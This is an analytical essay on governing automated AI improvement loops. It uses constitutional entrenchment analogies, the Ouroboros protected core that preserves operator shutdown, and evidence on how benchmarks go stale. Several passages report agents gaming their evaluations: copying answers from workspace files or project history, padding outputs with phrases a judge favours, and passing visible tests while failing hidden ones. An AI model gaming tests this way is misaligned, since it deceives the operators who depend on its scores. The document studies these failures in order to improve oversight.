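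Constitutions can create such uncertainty by requiring laws to be prospective, meaning they apply only to future conduct, and general, meaning they don't single anyone out. Vermeule uses invented statutes to show that neither requirement is enough alone. A law punishing everyone who has ever stolen is general in its wording, but legislators can check beforehand that they and their allies are safe. Prospective laws can still single people out, for example by punishing future thefts only by people with one rare surname.

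Prospectivity in a loop means that a revision applies only to candidates not yet proposed, so a reviewer can't change the test to pass a favoured candidate that has already failed it. The optimizer might resubmit the same code, so the rule must also treat copies of earlier candidates as already proposed. Generality means that a revision can't be written around one candidate's failure. For example, a revision could extend the time limit for every task, but not just for the one on which the leading candidate ran out of time.

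The delay also has to restart with each revision. The US Constitution once barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause until the same year. Vermeule points out that because this date was fixed, Congress was able to pass its ban in 1807 knowing exactly whom it would affect. Similarly, if an operator freezes the tests until round 500, a reviewer in round 499 can see who would gain from a change. If each revision instead has to wait 50 rounds after its approval, reviewers are less certain who would gain.

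Even so, a veil of ignorance works less well on the optimizer than on the reviewers. Unlike legislators, who can't choose the result of the next election, the optimizer chooses what it proposes next. If it learns that a revision is coming, it can prepare candidates to suit the revised test. The operator should therefore hide pending revisions from the optimizer where possible.

Veil rules also have drawbacks. Vermeule argues that they reduce people's motivation to act as well as their bias. In a loop, the team whose candidate lost because of a faulty test has the most reason to look for the fault, but less reason if the correction can't help that candidate. Applying corrections only to future candidates can also leave an injustice in place. If the Infinity Machine's reversed sorting score had made it discard a record-breaking network, its operator would surely have wanted that network back.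 Re-scoring every earlier candidate would recover it without singling it out, but a reviewer who had studied the old results could then predict the winner again.

Vermeule is more doubtful about making decisions last. In theory, people choose fairly if they'll have to live with a rule for years. In practice, they may care much more about the next few months, or write a decision so narrowly that it never applies again. The Supreme Court wrote narrowly in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election, by limiting its reasoning to "the present circumstances". A reviewer who grants a one-time exception to a promotion rule similarly avoids having to apply that decision to later cases.

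### Can a rule authorize its own replacement?

If operators entrench the procedure for revising tests, they'll sometimes need to revise that procedure too. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that no rule of change could lawfully amend itself. Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* sets out Ross's argument and a reply.

Suppose clause A says that an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it. Using that procedure, the states replace it with clause B, which requires only two-thirds. Ross represents the change as a deduction:

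1. If three-quarters of the states ratify an amendment, it is valid, and otherwise it isn't (clause A).
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified clause B.
3. Therefore clause B is valid.

But A and B contradict each other. An amendment ratified by 35 of the 50 states is valid under B and invalid under A. The conclusion therefore contradicts the premise that gave B its authority, and Ross holds that such a deduction can't make law.

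One could object that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross's defender can answer that B gets its authority only through a deduction that uses A, so the deduction still contains the contradiction. According to Suber, Ross's own solution was to assume an unwritten amendment clause that ranks above the written one and that nobody can change.

Suber thinks the logical problem is real but doesn't make self-amendment unlawful. He counts 47 US states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down such a change. On his view, law is what people accept as law, and it can remain valid despite a contradiction that would invalidate a proof.

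Self-amendment causes even less trouble in a program. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes a governance system as fixed operations acting on a changeable state. The system reads the current threshold from the state, decides whether a proposal passes, and then updates the state. If the proposal raises the threshold from 67% to 75%, then 67% applies to that vote and 75% to the next one. But Ross's invisible clause has a rough counterpart in the program that performs the update, because whoever can replace that program can override every rule in the state.

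### Closing the two-step route

If a protection doesn't cover itself, people can remove it and then change what it protected. Under the US Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the text doesn't explicitly protect that rule from amendment. Read literally, the Constitution allows three-quarters of the states to delete the rule with one amendment and then take away a small state's equal vote with another, without that state's consent.

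The reply is that the protecting clause must protect itself. Suber reports that most commentators read the Senate clause this way, because it would otherwise be pointless. A drafter can also state this outright, as in Suber's wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Section 74(1) of South Africa's constitution does this by applying the 75% requirement to both the founding values and "this subsection". Germany's Article 79(3) doesn't mention itself, but most German constitutional lawyers think it protects itself too.

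Ross objected that a sentence about itself has no meaning, because anyone who tries to work out what it refers to will never finish. Suber sides with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who answered that a clause that refers to itself has a definite meaning if it also refers to other rules, as this one does. The clause doesn't need a second clause to protect it, and a third to protect the second.

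The Infinity Machine's ban on editing its kernel is part of the kernel, so the ban also covers itself. An operator of another loop can look for gaps by asking what each protection depends on. If revising a test requires four approvals, the required number, the list of reviewers and the program that counts the votes all need at least as much protection as the test. Otherwise someone could leave the threshold at four and appoint four compliant reviewers.

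Hart also distinguished a power that its holder can give away from one that its holder can't. Operators have to decide which kind they hold. If they can surrender their power to revise the rules, one bad decision could leave them unable to correct anything later. A ban on permanently surrendering that power is therefore a good candidate for an unamendable rule, and it leaves the tests themselves open to correction.

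### Whether formal barriers work

There is surprisingly weak evidence that countries with harder amendment procedures amend their constitutions less often, as they should if formal barriers work as intended. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", which they measure by how often it amended its previous constitution. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, studied up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They note that measures of formal difficulty often have no significant correlation with amendment rates, and sometimes correlate with more frequent amendment.

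Constitutions ranked as equally hard to amend can be amended at very different rates. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a ranking in which the constitutions of Germany and Japan are among eight tied as the hardest to amend. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan went more than 75 years without amending its 1947 constitution.

Procedures may still matter despite these findings. Countries often keep much the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the earlier amendment rate may partly reflect the rule. The measure can also mislead badly, as it does in the US case. The previous US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was in force for only about eight years and was never amended. That counts as evidence of a rigid culture, even though there was a formal barrier to amendment, since every state had to agree.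 A count of all amendments is also weak evidence of whether the most protected clauses stayed unchanged.

The chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* treats it as still disputed how much amendment rules matter. The evidence is mixed, plausibly because a high threshold doesn't stop people who already agree. This should concern anyone who plans to use several similar models as reviewers, since those models may agree too readily. Human operators who waive their own rules whenever they become inconvenient also won't gain much from stricter ones.

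Software has an advantage over a written constitution because it can block a forbidden change. The evidence from countries therefore applies mainly to people who can override the software, and less to an optimizer that has no access to it.

### Cardano: thresholds that can change themselves

The blockchain Cardano has used a self-amending system since September 2024. Holders of its currency, ada, delegate votes to representatives. The operators who run the network vote on some proposals, and a constitutional committee checks whether most kinds of proposal comply with a written constitution. According to Talmon and Elem, a new constitution needs 67% of the representatives' active voting stake, 51% of the operators' stake and the committee's approval. They also report that the vote on the present constitution, enacted in February 2025, required 75% from the representatives.

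All these thresholds can be changed, which may leave a way around the operators' vote. In Talmon and Elem's account, changing a governance parameter, such as a threshold, requires approval from 67% of the representatives' stake and from the committee, but no vote by the operators. The representatives and the committee could therefore lower the operators' threshold for constitutional changes, then amend the constitution with little support from the operators. The approval requirements alone don't rule this out, but Cardano's constitution limits the range of some parameters, which may partly prevent it.

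The barrier is also lower than it looks from the percentages. In March 2026, holders had actively delegated only about 15.7% of the circulating ada, so two-thirds of that, or 10.5% of the supply, would be enough to carry the representatives' vote. The 20 largest representatives together held 63.6% of the active voting power, and about 94% of delegators did not switch representative during an eleven-month period.

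Cardano has tried self-amendment with about $235 million in its treasury in July 2026. Its experience doesn't show whether making some rules harder to change helps, because there is no comparable system with different thresholds. Talmon and Elem propose simulations to find out whether rules about rule changes should be harder to modify than operational rules, and whether repeated self-amendment settles down or cycles.

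### Ouroboros: a protected core in use

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example to an improvement loop. Its agent rewrites its own code, prompts and tools, and a panel of language models reviews each change before the agent adopts it. A written constitution guides the review, and its principles 0 to 4 form a protected core that the agent can't delete or demote. One requires review of self-modifications, and another preserves the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent.

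The owner chooses how much the agent may edit. The strictest mode blocks all changes to the agent's own code, a middle mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the loosest mode allows edits to those files after review. Because part of the protection depends on this setting, it is important that the agent can't change it. Other limits don't depend on the agent following written rules. A separate supervisor program handles the emergency stop before the agent sees the command, and the spending limit is also enforced outside the agent.

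One deployment, Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and made 1,085 changes to its own code. In a recent period, reviewers blocked 63.5% of its attempted changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of it resisting shutdown.

The core has therefore been used in practice, but nobody has tested its effect. Razzhigaev and colleagues followed a single agent, without a comparison agent that lacked the core, and they report no deliberate attempt to break the protections. The gate blocks a high proportion of changes, but that doesn't show it blocks the right ones. They acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. The system's strong benchmark results don't show the core's effect either, because they come from frozen versions of the agent.

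### Ostrom's levels and the choice of what to protect

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily actions, collective-choice rules govern how people change operational rules, and constitutional-choice rules govern how they change collective-choice rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies these levels to agents that act for a building's tenants, its operator and the electricity grid.

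In Ghoroghi's example, an office normally stays between 21 and 26 °C. A collective-choice rule lets the tenants' agent raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment, as long as it logs its consent. An absolute ceiling of 28 °C protects occupants who have no part in the bargain. Changing the ceiling requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

A checking program compares its central forecast directly with the negotiated limit, but adds a safety margin of 1.2 degrees before comparing it with the ceiling. A plan forecast to bring the top floor to 27.5 °C fails because the margin raises that to 28.7 °C, which is over the ceiling. A revised plan with a peak of 26.7 °C passes because the margin raises it to only 27.9 °C, just under the ceiling. An improvement loop could similarly use average results for ordinary scores and a cautious lower bound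 for an entrenched safety condition.

Ghoroghi has specified the system using invented numbers but hasn't built it or tested it in a building. The most useful part of the proposal for an AI improvement loop is its criterion for choosing which rules to make harder to change, adapted from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A rule belongs in the protected tier if the worst harm from letting the parties present change it, which typically falls on people who are absent, exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay.

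By that criterion, the operator's power to stop a loop clearly deserves protection, but a scoring formula usually doesn't. An operator might well have locked in the reversed sorting score along with everything else, and correcting it would then have required the hardest amendment procedure.

Copying delays from constitutions could make this much worse. South Africa requires at least 30 days of public notice before a constitutional amendment goes to parliament, and another 30 before the vote. At AIDE²'s pace, a loop would produce about 740 rewrites in those 60 days. The operator could pause promotions while waiting, but the loop would lose two months. Delays in a loop should therefore depend on the number of rounds or the time reviewers need.

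A demanding procedure can also build up a backlog. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated a process in which 1,000 citizens propose and dispute principles for an AI model, and a committee of 50 decides. With half the seats reserved for developers assumed to be honest, the process withstood up to 55% malicious citizens if they proposed harmful principles, and up to 80% if they flooded the committee with false disputes. But the flooding runs ended with an average of 2,737 items still waiting, and far fewer good proposals got through in time. The average backlog was 465 even with no malicious citizens.

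In this simulation, a fifth of newly settled principles entered a core that nobody could dispute again. If the committee admitted a harmful principle and it entered the core, the mistake was permanent. Beltoft and colleagues didn't vary the core in their main experiments, so they can't show whether locking principles in did more good than harm. They also haven't tried the process on a real model.

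Locking a rule also raises the question of who has the right to bind later operators. Under a principle of US constitutional law, which Posner and Vermeule re-examined in the Yale Law Journal in 2002, one legislature may not bind its successors. Later operators of a loop will usually know more about its faults than its founders did. The founders can reasonably insist that their successors give notice, consult independent reviewers and keep the ability to reverse a change. They have a much weaker case for making anyone keep a particular benchmark or formula, because those are the parts most likely to turn out wrong.

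## How quickly fixed tests stop working, and why

How long an operator can leave a test alone depends on how soon it becomes a *stale test*, one whose scores no longer track the quality it is supposed to measure. At least five causes can make a test stale. Some take years, and others can take effect within a single run.

| Cause | What goes wrong | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items | Tasks reject correct work or accept wrong work | On the first day, though the effect grows as systems improve |
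| Saturation | The best systems all get nearly the same score | When systems approach the top of the scale |
| Leakage | A model has seen the tasks or answers in training | With the next model trained on public data |
| Exploitation | The optimizer finds a way to score without doing the work | During a run |
| Evaluator change | A model acting as judge changes without notice | At any time |

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

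The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. The original version, from 2023, uses bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests, mostly written for the original fix, then check the agent's fix. Many of these tests proved unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

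OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

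In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for instance, called a new function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so an equally good fix that used a different name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so it is much higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The real share of defective problems is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, and a test can also be too lenient. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) checked solutions that had already passed against stronger tests, which rejected 17.7% of them for the typical agent among the top 30.

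These defects were there from the start, but they cause a larger share of failures as systems improve. Suppose that 16% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. The defects then cause 21% of the failures of a system that solves 30% of the sound tasks, but 79% of the failures of a system that solves 95% of them. At that point, an improvement loop based on failures mostly responds to faults in the test, and it can raise the score more by satisfying the faulty tests than by making the system better at programming.

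OpenAI also found leakage when it had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was another sign of leakage. In one of them, the model's reasoning recalled a setting from the project's later release notes. The hidden tests required that setting, though the description did not. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points leakage adds to a score.

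Scores kept rising after OpenAI gave up on the benchmark. *SLR-Eval* (2026) cites a result of 97% from the testing firm Vals AI in September 2026. That is about 485 of the 500 problems. OpenAI had found 82 of them flawed, which leaves 418, so the system must have passed more than 60 of the flawed ones. It may have learned the fixes in training or used the project's conventions to guess what the tests required, but neither would show that it had become a better programmer.

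### The replacement had the same fault

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects and require longer changes than the older tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined them, a researcher classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

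If 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must be passing some broken ones. This is partly because some tests accept incomplete work and partly because agents could look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied the fix from the project's history. An agent using GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. After DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of a rival.

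OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for leakage before recommending it, and found less than in SWE-bench Verified. It audited Pro's tasks for defects only afterwards, even though defects had been half of its case against Verified. A replacement test therefore needs an audit before anyone adopts it, and that audit must cover every fault that ended the old test, as well as new ones.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work that can take. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging possible faults, about two hours for each task that the main audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. For 223 of these 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, so not all of the 480 had been giving wrong results. But 141 of them had tests that demanded something the instructions never stated.

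Their most useful check was to give each rewritten instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. The team kept the rewrite only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. An independent correct solution exposes an overly narrow test much better than checking only that the official solution passes and an empty one fails. A narrow test easily meets both of those conditions because its author wrote it for the official solution.

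Dan and colleagues also closed off the internet. One model had copied official solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those passes held up once it couldn't reach GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Even so, the best system scored 99.4% on the revised benchmark when it came out in October 2026, failing only about four tasks. The revision made the scores more believable but left almost no room to measure progress, except among weaker systems. On a separate set of 51 hard tasks, the systems' scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

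Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing the audit's results, the tests' hidden requirements, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Automated improvement loops would benefit from the same rule, since some still rely on the old benchmarks. For example, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) compares its methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and also uses 50 from SWE-bench Verified.

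### How common saturation is

SWE-bench could be unusually fragile, because its tasks come from public code that nobody wrote as an exam. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks of many kinds and found that 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

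SE is the standard error of the difference, so R is the lead in units of chance variation. If the five scores are identical, S is 1. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when S is at least 0.7, meaning the lead is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a test with 500 questions is treated as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on that test and the fifth scores 77%, S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With all 500 questions counted, S would be 0.26, which is low. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when every question is counted, though their order from most to least saturated hardly changes. The study is therefore better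 evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. An operator therefore can't assume that a new benchmark will last.

Hiding the test data made no measurable difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, possibly because experts write harder questions. But the types of benchmark also differed in age, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which adding questions lowers S even when the scores stay the same.

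### Too little information in a pass

When a benchmark saturates, people usually respond by making its tasks harder. Dong and colleagues argue that the problem is often the scoring, because most benchmarks for agents reduce hours of work to a pass or a fail.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. With the original scores, the ten best models form three groups that differ by more than chance. When they counted only whether a model reached the level of the median human contestant, all ten tied, even though the tasks and solutions were the same. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, and the pass mark did not record by how much.

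Raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner split the newest top models into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. A single pass mark separates systems only near one level of ability. A loop that keeps improving will move past any such level, so it would keep needing a new mark.

The alternative is to give credit for quality. If J is a measured quantity such as speed, Dong and colleagues would score it as

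log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

where J_base is a simple baseline and J_ref a strong reference solution. Suppose the reference makes a program four times as fast. A solution that makes it twice as fast gets 0.5, one that matches the reference gets 1, and one that makes it eight times as fast gets 1.5. The score can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, and a solution that fails the correctness test gets 0.

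This works only for tasks that measure a quantity. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, 18 of 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and a sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks contained none. Graded scores also gave no finer ranking on MLE-bench, where passes and fails still separated the top models. Scoring a measured quantity also adds one more thing to game. Still, an operator whose test has saturated should check whether the scoring script computes a speed or an error and then discards it, because keeping that number takes much less work than writing new tasks.

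Questions that the strongest models all answer correctly, called saturated questions, may still provide some information about differences in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a judge compared answers to such questions in pairs. The results still predicted differences in ability, usually better than scoring each answer separately. This advantage shrank as the definition of a saturated question became stricter.

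### Reuse has done less harm than the theory allows

The argument for limiting feedback from a held-out set, as REUSE does, is based on the worst case. Experience in machine learning is more reassuring. Researchers used the same image-recognition tests for years. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in 2019, all the scores fell, but the models that had done better on the old tests mostly did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings on separate data and found little overfitting.

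Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, repeated this kind of test with AI agents. The agents trained models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records, and tried up to several hundred versions on each. After every attempt, they saw the model's score on the same validation data. Scores on data the agents never saw rose almost in step with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

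The proposed explanation is that successful strategies are simple. Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent given only that summary and the training data came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can't contain much information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the gains must have come mainly from the strategy. The agents also did at least as well when they learned only whether each attempt was a new best. Withholding scores, as REUSE does, may therefore do little harm.

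The result depended on the agents' access to the data. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted badly, often by training on those examples. In 38 of 102 saved versions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

It also depended on the size of the validation sets. The smallest had 5,000 examples, whereas loops that improve agents often have a few dozen tasks. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 points with 5,000 examples and 6.3 points with 40. By the earlier calculation, keeping the luckiest of 99 worthless proposals would produce a false gain of about 1.4 points with 5,000 examples and 16 with 40. This helps explain why ZayxShawn's agents, with 40 reused questions, made so many false promotions while these agents did not. An operator with thousands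 of examples behind a strict interface can probably reuse them for a long time, but this evidence doesn't show that an operator with 40 tasks can do the same.

Leakage can undermine even a large test set, and it can happen outside training and without anyone publishing the answers. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes an improvement loop in which the task description reveals the settings that the test will use, so the search produces programs fitted to those settings.

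### How often optimizers exploit their tests

An optimizer can also game a test without overfitting to particular examples. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper from Weco AI, which built AIDE², measures how often this happens. Three models from late 2025 each tried to improve code over 100 steps, guided by a public score.

On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The public score measured the speed of each program on its own, and a private test measured whether the program sped up the training of a whole model. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, the public score used some of the test cases and the private score used all of them. A result counted as hacking if the public score improved and the private one didn't. These rates are for the basic search.

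| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

Across all versions of the search, the rates were 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. Longer runs made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and 57.8 after a hundred.

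The word "hacking" is too strong for some of these cases. If an agent honestly doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 2% of a training run, the whole run becomes only 1% faster. That gain could be lost in the noise of the private test, and the study would then count it as hacking. The rates measure how often a gain on the narrow test failed to appear on the broader one, which is the important number for deciding how long to trust a test, whether or not the agent was cheating.

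Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of exploitation did not reliably reduce it. When they did so after each apparent improvement, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, found a similar pattern in larger programs. It gave agents 30 projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features in ways that the specification required. All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but with Claude Code, the hidden score was 43 to 48 points lower. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in project size. Some agents had stored the expected answers, but others had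 just built features that didn't work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer ones may do better than these figures suggest.

By contrast, successive versions of the AIDE² agent hacked less and less when Srikanth and colleagues tested them on KernelBench, which had played no part in selecting them. A plausible reason is that the loop selected its agents on private scores, but the experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the decline.

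### Failures in production

In those experiments, the researchers designed the tests to be incomplete. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports eleven kinds of failure from several months of running loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. They fall into four classes: biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong answer keys, and exploitation by the agent or optimizer.

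In one case, an agent scored 100% on 47 contract tasks because it had found saved copies of the answers in its workspace. Without those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. In another case, an optimizer found phrases that the judge favoured and added them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defective clauses.

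Other failures began with a mistake that the optimizer then made worse. In one case, a bug in the software that imported people's decisions marked some bad contracts as acceptable. The agent lost marks for correctly objecting to one of them, so the optimizer removed the correct rules about tax clauses from the agent's instructions. In another loop, a broken prompt caused the judge to give answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. Those default ratings happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real answers had been, so the loop promoted the broken prompt.

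A single wrong label among a hundred would do little harm in an ordinary evaluation, but an improvement loop can raise its score by matching that label. Wahi's report is limited evidence of how common this is, because it covers one engineer's systems, all built on one family of models, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. But it shows that these failures happen outside laboratories and that a test can fail within its first few rounds of use.

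### A judge that may have changed by itself

Operators who use a commercial model as a judge don't control that model, and their results can change within weeks. In an experiment reported in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), an agent chose among 11 prompting strategies and gradually favoured those that a judge preferred. Liu measured how strongly habits from one type of task carried over to another, with zero meaning no carryover. In May 2026, eight runs with GPT-4o as judge averaged 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same procedure and the same named version of GPT-4o all gave exactly zero.

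Liu concludes that someone had silently updated the model. That is possible but unconfirmed, because the experiment reached GPT-4o through a reseller. On 27 June, five runs through a different service averaged 1.25, so the effect had returned. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because the agent picked its strategies at random and even a judge with no preferences should have left small differences. A connection that returned no usable verdicts would explain the zeros better than a change in the judge's preferences.

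Either way, the problem for a loop is that the scores changed although nobody had edited the test, and recording the model's name and version did not reveal the change. A loop that compared a May candidate with a June one would have attributed the difference in scores to the candidates.

### Signs that a test has gone stale

Each of these causes leaves something that an operator can measure, but every sign can also appear when the test is fine.

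| Sign | Likely cause | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems score within sampling error of each other | Saturation | The systems really are equally good, or the sample is too small |
| Reviewers find correct work among the failures | Defective items | The task is ambiguous and reasonable reviewers disagree |
| A model can reproduce a task's wording or solution | Leakage | The solution is standard, or the question gave it away |
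| The development score rises but the score on fresh tasks doesn't | Exploitation or overfitting | The fresh set is too small or harder |
| A system passes a task that no honest system should pass | Exploitation or leakage | The task has a fair solution that its author overlooked |
| A fresh agent can't repeat a gain from a short description | Exploitation or overfitting | The improvement is real but complicated |
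| Saved outputs receive different scores than before | Evaluator change | The judge's answers normally vary |

Small samples probably cause the most false alarms. Wahi's system raises a warning when the score on the development tasks rises and the held-out score doesn't. Many of its held-out sets had only four to eight tasks. On eight tasks, a real improvement of five percentage points amounts to less than half a task, so the held-out score will often stay the same and the system will raise a false warning.

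Reviewers make mistakes as well. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro by Dan and colleagues, engineers left 45 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged because the suspected fault wasn't there. More than half of those 45 had been flagged because their instructions supposedly gave away the solution. A flag from an automated audit is a reason to check the task, since removing every flagged task would also remove many good ones.

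Impossible tasks are easy to add and unusually informative. Wahi discovered that agents had copied answers because they passed a contract task with an absurd answer key that no competent reading could produce. Wahi now plants such tasks on purpose. The operator should leave them out of the development signal, because an optimizer repeatedly scored on the same failure may learn the absurd answer.

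Reproducing a gain from a short description is the only one of these checks with measured error rates. When Bertran and colleagues used summaries of up to 128 tokens, the check caught all 38 overfitted versions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. They had encouraged the agents to overfit as blatantly as possible, so the check would probably miss some subtler cases.

The operator can detect changes in a judge by having it score a set of saved outputs several times at the start, to measure its normal variation, and repeating this in every epoch. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) recommends checking a judge's verdicts against labelled examples or an independent judge when they shift unusually, because the shift alone doesn't show what caused it. Steady verdicts are weak evidence that the judge is correct, since it can keep making the same mistake.

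## Which standard should judge a new standard

Once an operator knows a test has gone stale, someone still has to decide whether the proposed replacement is better, and that decision needs its own standard. The standard could be the old criteria, the new criteria, a fixed reference, or people's judgement of what the system is for. The same revision can be an improvement by one of these standards and a step backward by another.

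### A coding test that ignores security

Suppose a loop improves a coding agent using 100 programming tasks, and a program passes if it does what the task asks. The operator then learns that many of the passing programs would let an attacker in. The proposed test requires a program to work and to withstand a set of attacks. Two candidate agents are waiting for promotion.

| Candidate | Working programs (old test) | Working and secure programs (new test) |
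|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 40 |

The old test would promote A and the new one would promote B. The revision looks like a mistake by the old criteria, because the promoted system scores 85 instead of 90, but like a clear improvement by the new criteria, because it scores 40 instead of 20.

Neither result is informative. For any test T, let c(T) be the candidate that scores highest on it. Then

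old(c(old)) ≥ old(c(new)) and new(c(new)) ≥ new(c(old)).

Both inequalities hold for every pair of tests, good or bad. A revised test can at best tie with the old one when the operator compares them by the old test's scores, and it can never lose when the operator compares them by the revised test's scores.

Suppose someone instead proposes a test that measures only security. A program that does nothing withstands every attack, so a candidate that writes only such programs would get a perfect score, and the new scores would support this revision. The old scores would rightly count against it, but they also count against the sensible revision that promotes B.

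A fixed reference can do better if it contains the right examples. Suppose people have labelled 40 programs, 20 as acceptable and 20 as unacceptable because they give wrong output. If the acceptable programs are all secure, both tests agree with all 40 labels, and a rule like the Red Queen system's keeps the old test when there is a tie. If six of the acceptable programs have weaknesses that nobody looked for, the new test agrees with only 34 labels and loses to the old one, even though it is right to reject those six.

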